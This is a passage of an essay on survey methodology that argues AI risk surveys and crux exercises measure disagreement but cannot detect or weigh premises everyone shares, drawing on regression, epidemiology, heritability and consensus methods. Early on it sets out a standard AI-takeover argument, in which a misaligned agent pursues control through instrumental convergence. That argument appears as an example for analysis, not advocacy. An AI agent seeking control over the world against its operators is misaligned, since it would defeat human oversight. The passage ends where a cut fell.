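# Why surveys detect disagreement but not premises nobody disputes

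## What AI risk surveys and crux exercises measure

For more than a decade, people have tried to measure researchers' disagreement about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be. Some send questionnaires to hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. Others bring together a few people with opposing views to look for the claim their disagreement depends on. Both methods find differences by comparing answers, so they can miss a claim that an argument about AI risk depends on but every participant accepts.

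Suppose two researchers answer a survey question about how long "takeoff" will last, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than that. One answers six months and the other thirty years, so the survey shows that they disagree. It does not show their shared belief that a takeoff will happen, because no question covered it. Their answers would look the same whether or not that belief was well founded.

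The pair is invented, but *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of interviews with 17 AI safety specialists in 2023 and early 2024, contains a similar one. David Krueger found it highly plausible that less than a month would separate something like the status quo from "superhuman AI systems running amok". Ajeya Cotra expected several months to a couple of years. The two estimates are far apart, but both are of how long a transition will take.

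### Premises, items and presuppositions

A premise is a claim that an argument needs in order to reach its conclusion, whether or not anyone states it. The story of catastrophe that came up most often in those interviews can serve as an example. Set out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone builds an AI agent capable enough to take control of the world if it tried.
2. The agent's goals do not quite match those of the people who operate it.
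3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over the world.
4. So the agent will try to take control, and will succeed.

The third line is a version of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require the same intermediate steps. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted the story to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it.

These arguments depend heavily on the terms "goal" and "agent". A goal is an outcome that a system is said to pursue. On some accounts, a system pursues an outcome if its behaviour reliably brings it about, while others require that something inside the system represent the outcome. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, usually over many steps. Two interviewees thought that only systems with enough agency were worth worrying about, because most disaster scenarios required long-term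 goals, which a language model by itself did not have.

"Takeoff" is the usual account of how an AI system becomes highly capable, and people normally describe it as fast or slow. In a "hard" takeoff, AI takes over AI research and progresses to superintelligence within months, days or even hours. Four interviewees thought this likely and one thought it unlikely. Because a slow takeoff is still a takeoff, answering "slow" does not express doubt that one will happen.

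An undisputed premise is one that everyone in the group under study accepts, whether or not it is true. All 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* were already at least somewhat persuaded that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent ruin. The interviewer asked them which research would reduce that risk the most. Any argument for a particular answer assumes that this risk exists, which none of them disputed. Some people in a wider sample of AI researchers would dispute it.

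The remaining terms belong to the craft of asking questions. An item is one question or statement in a survey, together with its answer options. The instrument is the whole questionnaire or procedure, including the rules for processing the answers. Variance measures how much the answers to an item differ. To compute it, take each answer's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares:

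variance = (1/n) × Σ (answer − average answer)²

Suppose four people put the chance of some event at 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The average is 10%. The answers differ from the average by −5, −5, 0 and 10 percentage points, the squares of these differences are 25, 25, 0 and 100, and the variance is the average of those squares, 37.5. If all four had answered 10%, the average would be the same and the variance would be zero.

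High variance in survey answers shows only that respondents disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems with million-dollar prizes, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. AI solved one in September 2026. The spread in the answers correctly measured how far apart the experts were, but not which of them were right. Likewise, a variance of zero would show that the experts agreed, but not whether they were right.

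A presupposition is a claim that must be true for any direct answer to a question to be correct. "In what year did Anna stop smoking?" presupposes that Anna once smoked and then stopped. If she never smoked, every year is a wrong answer. "How long will takeoff last?" presupposes that there will be a takeoff. Someone who expects no takeoff has no correct answer to give, while someone who does expect one will probably notice nothing odd about the question. A claim that a question presupposes can also be a premise in an argument, as "there will be a takeoff" often is.

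Survey designers can ask about a presupposition directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a two-part question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined, in short, as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a tolerable cost. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Then they gave the year in which they expected this, if it happened at all. The median expert answer (the middle one when all are put in order) was 80% to the first part and 2050 to the second. Had the institute asked only for the year, the survey would not have recorded the remaining 20% chance that the panel would not reach this agreement before 2100.

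### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Surveys of AI researchers about the long-term future mostly aim to measure how opinions are distributed. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people worried about machine superintelligence while others thought it science fiction, and that they wanted to find out "what the distribution of opinions actually is". AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series with that aim, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

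For judging what a questionnaire can reveal, having the full list of questions and knowing who saw which of them matters more than having the latest numbers, and AI Impacts has published both for the 2023 round of ESPAI. In October 2025, Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study of how 241 language models answer ESPAI's general question about existential risk, used the wording of the 2023 round. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

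In October 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey. It contacted everyone it could find contact details for who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues, five conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey had 738 participants and invited authors from only two conferences.

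The AI Impacts survey's response rate sounds low, and critics have asked whether people who already worry about AI were keener to reply. Grace responds that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and that AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, so that uninterested people would answer too. Comparable surveys with very long mailing lists can expect a response rate of around 10%. The strongest evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 5%, as the whole sample did. Grace concedes that this evidence doesn't rule out bias, but it makes a large one unlikely. Even if all 20,000 people had replied, the survey would not have measured their views on questions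 that AI Impacts did not ask.

To fit in more questions, AI Impacts sent most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so nobody saw the whole questionnaire. For instance, each respondent got four of the 39 items about when AI would be able to do a particular task, which gave about 250 estimates per task. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so these small numbers don't mean that most people skipped the question, as readers have sometimes assumed.

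Random assignment also let AI Impacts test the effect of its own wording. Everyone asked about timing gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the answers of those who supplied probabilities implied 34 years. Because the versions were assigned at random, the gap comes almost entirely from the form of the question.

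The gap was even larger between HLMI and "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Doing all tasks and doing all occupations seem like nearly the same achievement, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts differ. The cause may be the wording, or the questions about specific jobs that came just before.

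AI Impacts derived the year 2047 by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three pairs, averaging the curves of all 1,714 people who had answered, and finding the year in which the average curve reached 50%. No respondent need have written down that year. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve choices that could have been made differently. The processing rules therefore count as part of the instrument.

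Averaging also hides how far people differ, so Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual curves next to the average one. They caution that the confidence interval around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people had answered. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, even if opinions differ as much as before.

The survey had three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate item asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, with "extremely bad" as one possible outcome. The medians were 5% or 10%. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Other items covered what follows HLMI, including a rapid acceleration of technology. For each item, ESPAI provides a typical answer, the spread around it, and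 often some idea of how both change with the wording.

### Crux exercises

A crux is a claim that would change someone's position in a disagreement if they changed their mind about it. Suppose Ruth and Omar disagree about whether governments should pause AI development. Ruth supports a pause, but would oppose it if she came to think that takeoff will last decades. Omar opposes a pause, but would support it if he came to think that takeoff will last months. The length of takeoff is then a crux for both of them.

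A crux exercise is a structured way of finding such claims. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that ran workshops on reasoning, taught a version for two people called "double crux". The participants first state their disagreement as exactly as they can. Each then lists the claims behind their own view and asks whether learning that a claim was false would change their mind. They set aside the claims that would not, along with any they agree on. This leaves a claim that matters to both and that they disagree about, which they can break down in the same way or try to settle with evidence. In versions built on forecasting, participants also assign probabilities, which the organisers use to calculate how much each claim contributes to the disagreement. The exercise produces a short list of cruxes, ideally each tied to an observable event, whether or not the participants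 end up agreeing.

Surveys can do a similar job for whole groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff of the AI company Anthropic to look for the "core source of disagreement" about AI's economic effects. The groups differed widely on what AI will be able to do. 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Among both staff and US workers, however, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in the two groups.

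So the link does not help explain why the two groups differ, though it may matter a great deal to what each group predicts. If losing tasks to AI leads to less unemployment than both groups suppose, both will have forecast too much unemployment, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. Sacher and colleagues did find the link, however, because they asked about both people's own jobs and unemployment and could see that the answers were related.

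### Two claims about shared premises

It is easy to run together two complaints about surveys and crux exercises, one about dependence and one about detection.

The complaint about dependence is that surveys and crux exercises cannot show how much a conclusion depends on a premise that all participants share. If AI Impacts added the question "Will there be a takeoff?" to its survey and every respondent answered yes, readers would learn that all the respondents hold this belief. They would not learn how much the respondents' estimates of extinction risk depend on it, because the sample would include no doubters whose estimates they could compare. Researchers could ask respondents to suppose that there will be no takeoff and estimate the risk again. Whether this solves the problem depends on how reliable people's answers to such a question are.

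The complaint about detection is that surveys and crux exercises often don't reveal the premise, either because nobody included a question about it or because the other questions assumed the answer. This is a weaker claim than the complaint about dependence, which says "cannot" rather than "often". It is also a different kind of claim because it concerns what question writers tend to ask, so it can be true of one questionnaire and false of another. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked whether AGI would arrive and then asked when, which let doubters record their doubt.

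Better questions could fully answer the complaint about detection without addressing the complaint about dependence, so the two complaints call for different evidence. Whether answers that do not vary can reveal dependence is a question of statistics and logic, and the answer would be the same for a survey on any subject. Finding out how often premises go undetected requires reading the questionnaires.

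## Why a belief that everyone shares explains no differences

To explain a disagreement statistically, an analyst looks for something that varies with people's answers. If people who expect a fast takeoff give higher estimates of extinction risk than people who expect a slow one, then beliefs about speed may explain part of the spread in estimates. A belief that everyone holds does not vary, so it can't explain any of the spread.

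### Variance, correlation and regression

Take the item "Will there be a takeoff?" and score each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The average score is then the share of people who answered yes, which we can call p. Each yes lies 1 − p above the average and each no lies p below it. Squaring these distances and averaging them gives the variance:

variance = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is largest, at 0.25, when respondents split evenly. It is 0.09 when 90% say yes, about 0.01 when 99% do, and zero when everyone does.

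Analysts usually measure whether the answers to two items go together with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. They multiply each person's distance from the average on one item by the same person's distance from the average on the other, and average these products to get the covariance. They then divide by the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances:

correlation = covariance / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

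If everyone gives the same answer to x, every distance on x is zero. The covariance and the standard deviation of x are then both zero, so the correlation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

An undefined correlation is different from a correlation of zero. If doubters and believers had both answered and given the same average risk estimate, the correlation would be zero, which would be some evidence that the premise matters little to the estimates. With no doubters, the correlation is undefined and provides no evidence either way.

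The same thing happens in a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to an outcome. A simple regression for risk estimates might be:

risk estimate = a + b × premise + other influences

Here a is the intercept, the estimate to expect from someone who rejects the premise, and b is the premise's weight, the amount that accepting it adds. If everyone accepts the premise, it equals 1 for every respondent, and the equation becomes:

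risk estimate = (a + b) + other influences

Suppose the average estimate is 15%. An intercept of 15 and a weight of 0 fit the answers as well as an intercept of 0 and a weight of 15. In the first case, the premise has no effect on the estimate. In the second, people who gave up the premise would see no risk. Surveying a thousand more people who accept the premise would make the 15% more precise, but would not help to divide it between the intercept and the weight.

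Users of statistical software find out by accident that a regression can't estimate the effect of a variable that never varies. Hoaglin (2012), replying on a mailing list to someone whose 85 observations apparently all had the same value of x, explained that such an x cannot be distinguished from the constant in the regression line, and that "the data provide no information on change in x". *MLR Model Assumptions*, a textbook chapter on multiple regression, rules this case out by requiring every explanatory variable to have a standard deviation above zero. It also gives an example in which the program printed "NA" instead of an estimate for the number of adults in a household, because that variable duplicated information already in the regression, namely the household's size and its number of children.

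### When almost everyone agrees

Surveys rarely find perfect unanimity, but even a nearly unanimous belief can explain little of the disagreement on another question. Suppose 98 of 100 respondents expect a takeoff and 50 of the 100 support a pause in AI development. If the two who don't expect a takeoff both oppose the pause, the two beliefs are linked as strongly as these totals allow, yet all 50 supporters and 48 of the 50 opponents still expect a takeoff.

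Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, give a formula for the highest correlation that two yes/no variables can reach. If p and q are the two shares of yes answers, it is:

maximum correlation = (min(p, q) − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With p = 0.98 and q = 0.5, the correlation is 0.01 / 0.07, or about 0.14. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one item that the other accounts for. So even if nobody would support a pause without expecting a takeoff, the takeoff item would account for only 2% of the variance in views on a pause. An analyst who ranked items by correlation would probably put it near the bottom.

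Pohle and colleagues consider this a defect of the correlation coefficient. In one of their examples, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died (1%), compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients (12%). Yet the correlation between vaccination and recovery was only 0.23, and it could not have exceeded 0.28 because 94% of all the patients recovered. They recommend measures that reach 1 whenever the link is as strong as the totals allow, such as Yule's Q, which was 0.86 in Leicester.

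Yule's Q is less help with the 100 respondents. To compute it, one counts the people with each combination of answers:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

In this case a is the number of believers who support the pause (50), b the believers who oppose it (48), c the doubters who support it (0) and d the doubters who oppose it (2). Q is therefore 100/100 = 1, the highest possible value. But if one doubter supported the pause and one more believer opposed it, Q would be 0, and if both doubters supported it, Q would be −1. These are the only values Q can take with these totals, so it depends entirely on how the two doubters answer. If those two changed their minds about takeoff, Q would become zero divided by zero. Pohle and colleagues define all their measures only for shares strictly between 0 and 1.

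### Five respondents who share a mistake

An invented example shows how a shared premise can distort every answer without leaving a trace. Five people estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying three probabilities:

- A is the chance that someone builds an AI agent capable of taking control of the world.
- B is the chance that, if so, the agent's goals do not match those of its operators.
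- C is the chance that an agent with such goals then succeeds in taking control.

All five put A at 0.95 and C at 0.5, and they disagree only about B. The last column of the table shows the answers they would have given if they had put A at 0.3.

| Respondent | A | B | C | Risk (A × B × C) | Risk with A at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0475 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1425 | 0.045 |
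| 3 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2375 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3325 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4275 | 0.135 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2375 | 0.075 |

The risk estimates range from under 5% to almost 43%. Their correlation with B is exactly 1, so B explains all of the variation. Someone looking for the source of the disagreement would correctly pick B.

Suppose the correct value for A is 0.3. All five respondents have then overestimated the risk by a factor of more than three, and the mean should have been 7.5% instead of 23.75%. Nobody could detect this error from the pattern of answers, because five people who had A right would have produced the same pattern at a lower level. Respondent 5's estimate is nine times respondent 1's in both columns, and the correlation with B is 1 in both.

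Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition and shows where A has gone:

log risk = log A + log B + log C

Since A and C are the same for everyone, log A + log C is a constant, the intercept in a regression of log risk on log B. From the intercept, an analyst could work out that each respondent multiplies B by 0.475, but not whether 0.475 came from 0.95 × 0.5 or from, say, 0.76 × 0.625. Asking respondents for A directly would show that everyone says 0.95, but not whether 0.95 is right.

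Mistakes about B are much easier to notice than mistakes about A. The five respondents all give different estimates of B, and there is presumably one best estimate given the evidence, so anyone who sees their answers can tell that at least four of them missed it. When all five make the same mistake about A, their answers match, and readers are more likely to take the agreement as a sign of knowledge than of error.

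### When everyone smokes

Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, imagined a world in which everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers there could compare sick people with healthy ones (a case-control study) or follow a group over time to see who fell ill (a cohort study). Neither study would link smoking to lung cancer, because the sick and the healthy would have smoked the same amount. The researchers would find that the people who fell ill were more susceptible to the disease, and would conclude that lung cancer was genetic.

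Rose added that in one sense they would be right. If everyone smokes, individual susceptibility determines who gets lung cancer, though it does not explain why so many people get it. Smoking corresponds to A in the example of the five respondents, and susceptibility to B.

In reality, researchers studying smoking were lucky that their populations contained about equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, because a yes/no variable varies most when the split is even. Soft drinking water, which some suspected of contributing to heart disease, was harder to study. Rose reports no discernible relation within Scotland between the hardness of a town's water and its death rate from cardiovascular disease, because all Scottish water was soft. Across the whole United Kingdom, where water varies much more, the correlation was −0.67. That doesn't prove that soft water kills people, and Rose called the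 effect only possible, but researchers had to look outside Scotland to find even the correlation. Comparing different groups of people can similarly expose a premise that everyone in one group shares.

Rose used such cases to distinguish the causes of cases, which explain why one person in a population falls ill and another does not, from the causes of incidence, which explain why the population has as much of the disease as it does. Rose illustrated this with blood pressure among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Individuals differed by about the same proportion in both groups, perhaps for much the same reasons, which Rose took to be mainly genetic. But high blood pressure was common among the civil servants and absent among the nomads. Researchers could fully explain why one civil servant's blood pressure was higher than another's and still not know why high blood pressure was common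 in London.

Risk surveys raise questions about both cases and incidence. The question about cases is why one AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. The question about incidence is why the medians in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were 5% or 10%, and not a tenth or five times as much. Comparing respondents can help explain why their estimates differ, but a premise they all accept can help explain only the overall level of those estimates.

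A cause can also look minor when people do differ in their exposure to it. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001), a commentary on Rose's paper, reports figures from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variance between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so knowing that someone smokes is a poor guide to whether that person will, even though hardly any non-smokers in the study died of it. The share of variance that a factor explains is therefore a bad measure of how much it matters, especially for an undisputed premise, whose share is zero.

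### Why the number of fingers is barely heritable

Geneticists have a similar problem with the word "heritable". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* explains, the heritability of a trait is the proportion of its variance in a population that comes from genetic variance:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

Block (1996), in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, applies this to fingers and toes. Genes cause almost everyone to develop five fingers on each hand, so the number is clearly genetic in the ordinary sense. But its heritability is almost certainly very low, because the genes for five fingers are nearly universal and nearly all the variation comes from the environment. Most people with a different number lost some in accidents or were affected before birth, for instance when their mothers took thalidomide.

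A trait can be highly heritable even if genes do not directly produce it, just as it can have low heritability even if genes have a lot to do with it. Block points out that when only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable, because the difference between wearers and non-wearers matched a difference in chromosomes.

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, made the more general point that the genetic variance in a trait can be small either because genes hardly affect the trait or because the population varies little in the genes that do. Analysis of variance, the usual method of dividing variation among its sources, cannot distinguish these possibilities. Its results describe a particular population at a particular time, and a different mix of genes or environments could change them completely.

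The same ambiguity affects premises that are almost undisputed. Suppose that a share p of respondents accept a premise and that their average risk estimate is d percentage points higher than the doubters'. This difference contributes p(1 − p) × d² to the variance of the estimates. If 98% accept the premise and d is 30 points, the contribution is 0.0196 × 900, or about 17.6. A premise that half the respondents accept contributes the same amount if d is only 8.4 points. Someone who looked only at these contributions would think the two premises equally important, although the first shifts estimates more than three times as far.

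Lewontin also explains why it can be a mistake to ask how much of a result is due to each of its causes. If two men build a wall and each lays bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one man only makes mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the finished wall would not tell us who contributed more. The five respondents' estimates are like the second wall. No part of the 23.75% belongs to A, because without A there would be nothing for B and C to multiply. We can still ask how much the estimate would change if A were different.

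### Asking respondents to drop the premise

The comparison with smoking is imperfect, because a cigarette affects a smoker's lungs whether or not the smoker knows anything about it, while a premise affects a risk estimate only if the person uses it as a reason. Two people may both expect a takeoff, for example, but only one may base a risk estimate on it, while the other worries only about criminals using today's systems.

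Survey respondents can also say what they would conclude without a premise, whereas a lifelong smoker cannot tell a doctor what would have happened to their lungs without cigarettes. A survey could ask: "Suppose that nobody ever builds an AI agent capable of taking control of the world. What would you then think the risk of an AI catastrophe is?" In the invented example, respondent 3 would answer zero. If asked to suppose instead that someone certainly will build such an agent, respondent 3 would answer 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The premise therefore raises this respondent's estimate by 25 percentage points. A survey can measure this effect with two answers from one person, even if all respondents agree on the premise.

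These answers also show how much an error in the premise would matter. A respondent's overall estimate should follow from the two conditional ones:

risk = A × (risk if the premise is true) + (1 − A) × (risk if it is false)

For respondent 3, lowering A from 0.95 to 0.3 reduces the risk from 23.75% to 7.5%. For someone who saw other routes to catastrophe and put the risk at 10% even without such an agent, the same correction would reduce the estimate from about 24% to 14.5%. Their original estimates are almost the same, and only the question about dropping the premise shows that respondent 3's estimate depends on it much more.

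So a survey can measure the weight of a shared premise by asking people to suppose it is false, but not by comparing people who all hold it. Epidemiologists can similarly run an experiment. Rose describes a trial with about 1,500 smokers at high risk of heart and lung disease, in which a random half received counselling to help them quit. If everyone smoked, a trial like that could create the missing non-smokers, though it might take decades to show an effect on lung cancer, far longer than asking someone to suppose that a premise is false.

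Asking people what they would estimate without the premise is also less reliable. In the AI Impacts survey, changing the form of the question doubled the forecast time to high-level machine intelligence, even though the question was about what people actually expected. A question about a world they don't expect is probably harder to answer consistently. Many people also don't arrive at a risk estimate by multiplying probabilities. If someone's 10% began as a general impression, or as roughly what their colleagues say, their answer without the premise may be a new guess rather than a report of how they reached the old one.

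Some premises are also hard to negate clearly in a survey question. Most respondents could imagine that takeoff never happens. They would have more trouble with "Suppose that AI systems never have goals", because it leaves open whether these systems still write software, run companies or carry out long plans on someone's instructions. Respondents would fill in these details differently, and their answers would partly reflect the details they chose.

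The answers are still useful, especially if the question specifies what else stays the same. But they show how much the premise affects a person's reasoning, not how likely it is to be true. Respondent 3 could report the 25 points perfectly and still be wrong to put A at 0.95. And a survey can include such a question only if whoever writes it has already noticed the premise.

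## Agreement that surveys record and agreement they miss

Surveys often measure agreement as well as disagreement, and some researchers run them only to measure agreement. In a poll that Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published in 2009, 75 of 77 climatologists who worked mainly on climate change said that human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. The finding was that their answers hardly varied. Panels of economists also answer regular polls on whether they agree with statements about trade or taxes.

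### Methods built to find agreement

In Q methodology, a technique from psychology for studying viewpoints, participants sort a few dozen cards, each with a statement on it, from "most disagree" to "most agree". The analyst then groups people who sorted the cards in similar ways. If all the groups put a card in about the same place, the analyst reports it as a consensus statement. Researchers usually take the statements from interviews and press reports, so the cards contain things people have already said about the topic.

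In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) present a more ambitious method from anthropology, cultural consensus theory, for fieldworkers who know neither the right answers to their questions nor which informants know them. The method estimates both from the informants' agreement with one another. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* likens this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the test-takers' answers.

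The theory makes three assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone. People answer independently, so they match only because of what they know or because their guesses coincide. And each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. Romney and colleagues call this chance the person's competence, D. On a true/false question, two people i and j who both know the answer always match. If at least one of them is guessing, they match half the time:

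match rate = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / 2

so

DᵢDⱼ = 2 × match rate − 1

Suppose Ana and Ben give the same answer to 86% of the questions, Ana and Carla to 72.5%, and Ben and Carla to 70%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of Ana's competence. So Ana knows 90% of the answers, Ben 80% and Carla 50%. The analyst can work this out without an answer key, and then infer the key by giving more weight to people with higher competence. If someone with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and someone with 0.2 answers "false", the probability that "true" is correct is about 86%.

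Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who had answered 40 general knowledge questions. The competences they estimated from matches correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' actual scores, and the method recovered the right answer to every question but one. The exception was the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students answered "true", so the method took their shared mistake as the correct answer. Romney and colleagues concede that they can never completely guard against such errors.

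Romney and colleagues also analysed the answers of 24 people in a Guatemalan town who had classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. All 24 agreed about nine of them, including measles (contagious) and arthritis (not contagious). These nine items would be useless in a regression, but in cultural consensus theory they count as a match for every pair of informants, which raises everyone's estimated competence. The method can also detect a lack of consensus. When people in the same town classified the diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the answers did not fit the model, and Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no common set of beliefs about this.

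A survey can also compare how much people agree with how much they think they agree. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, did this for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked 327 researchers with recent publications whether they agreed with 32 statements, and also what share of their colleagues would agree. Some of the predictions were far off:

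| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) | 88% | 65% |

Part of the gap in the last two rows may come from the method. Respondents chose among five ranges, such as 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues scored each range at its midpoint, so no average prediction could be higher than 90%. People who are unsure also tend to guess near the middle. Still, only 11% of respondents expected agreement on the value of other fields to be as high as it was.

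Michael and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers partly because authors often appeal to premises they believe are settled, and lose much of their audience if they are wrong. The team therefore looked partly for views that people in the field seemed to take for granted. They found some near-consensus. For example, 89% of respondents agreed that NLP research had been good for the world so far.

### Asked, unasked and presupposed premises

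These methods can all record unanimity, but only about a statement that someone has put to the respondents. Suppose every researcher in a field expects a takeoff. Whether a survey picks this up depends on which of three things its authors did with the premise:

| The premise is | Example of an item | What a doubter could do | Results if nobody doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | "Will there be a takeoff?" | Answer "no" | 100% "yes" |
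| Unasked | "Will AI raise unemployment?" | Write a comment, if there is space for one | Nothing about takeoff |
| Presupposed | "How long will takeoff last?" | Skip the item, or answer it anyway | A range of lengths |

A survey measures how many people accept a premise only if it asks them about it. If a question only presupposes the premise, doubts may still show up in the responses. Michael and colleagues let respondents mark a question as "ill-posed" and add comments. One statement in their survey was that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Some respondents objected that AI systems do not make decisions, because every such "decision" goes back to choices that people made.

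Traces like these are easy to miss, because people often answer questions they consider faulty. Many respondents complained that Michael and colleagues had not defined "understand" in the items about whether AI models understand language. Yet only 3% to 5% marked any given item as ill-posed. So a lack of objections to an item doesn't show that everyone accepts what it presupposes.

Surveys often leave out shared premises because people write questions about what they have heard others dispute. Michael and colleagues, for example, wanted issues that researchers often discussed and publicly disagreed about, so they drew up a long list and voted to cut it to about 30. That was sensible for a 20-minute survey, but a premise that nobody has questioned is unlikely to make even the long list. Looking for views that people take for granted helps only with those the authors notice, and the authors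 belong to the same field as their respondents.

Textbook advice also favours items that divide people. Clark and Watson (1995), in *Constructing Validity*, a guide to writing psychological tests, see little point in statements that virtually everyone will endorse, such as "Sometimes I am happier than at other times". They mention a common rule of dropping any true/false item on which more than 95% of people give the same answer. *We Can Do Better*, a primer on measuring attitudes, recommends trying out draft items on 50 to 75 people, partly to find those whose answers vary too little. This advice makes sense for tests and for studies of disagreement, because both need items that tell people apart. But a researcher who wants to know what a group takes for granted needs the items it excludes.

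A questionnaire can lose an item because people agree with it. In *A Bifactor Measure of Societal Stigma Toward Eating Disorders and Obesity*, the questionnaire's developers tested 66 statements and deleted eleven because the answers were too lopsided. One of the eleven was "Eating disorders can have serious physical health consequences". Surveys that use the shortened questionnaire therefore won't record agreement with that statement.

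In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made the classic argument that putting the same question to everyone implies "an agreement about which questions are worth asking". He and his colleagues had searched the files of French polling institutes for questions about education. They found fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963, but more than 200 from the years after May 1968, when student protests had made education a political problem. Even then, the institutes often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools but very rarely whether the curriculum should change.

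Bourdieu blamed this on the people who paid for the polls, whose concerns were political. Academic surveys have different sponsors, but somebody still has to find a question interesting enough to include. Bourdieu's claim goes too far if it means that respondents must share the pollster's view of what is worth asking, because they can refuse to answer. Bourdieu complained that newspapers often left these refusals out of their percentages.

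### Nine statements from 42 interviews

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct attempt to explain disagreement about AI risk with a survey, and it illustrates what such surveys record and what they leave out. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field asked AI experts to rate nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, 111 took part.

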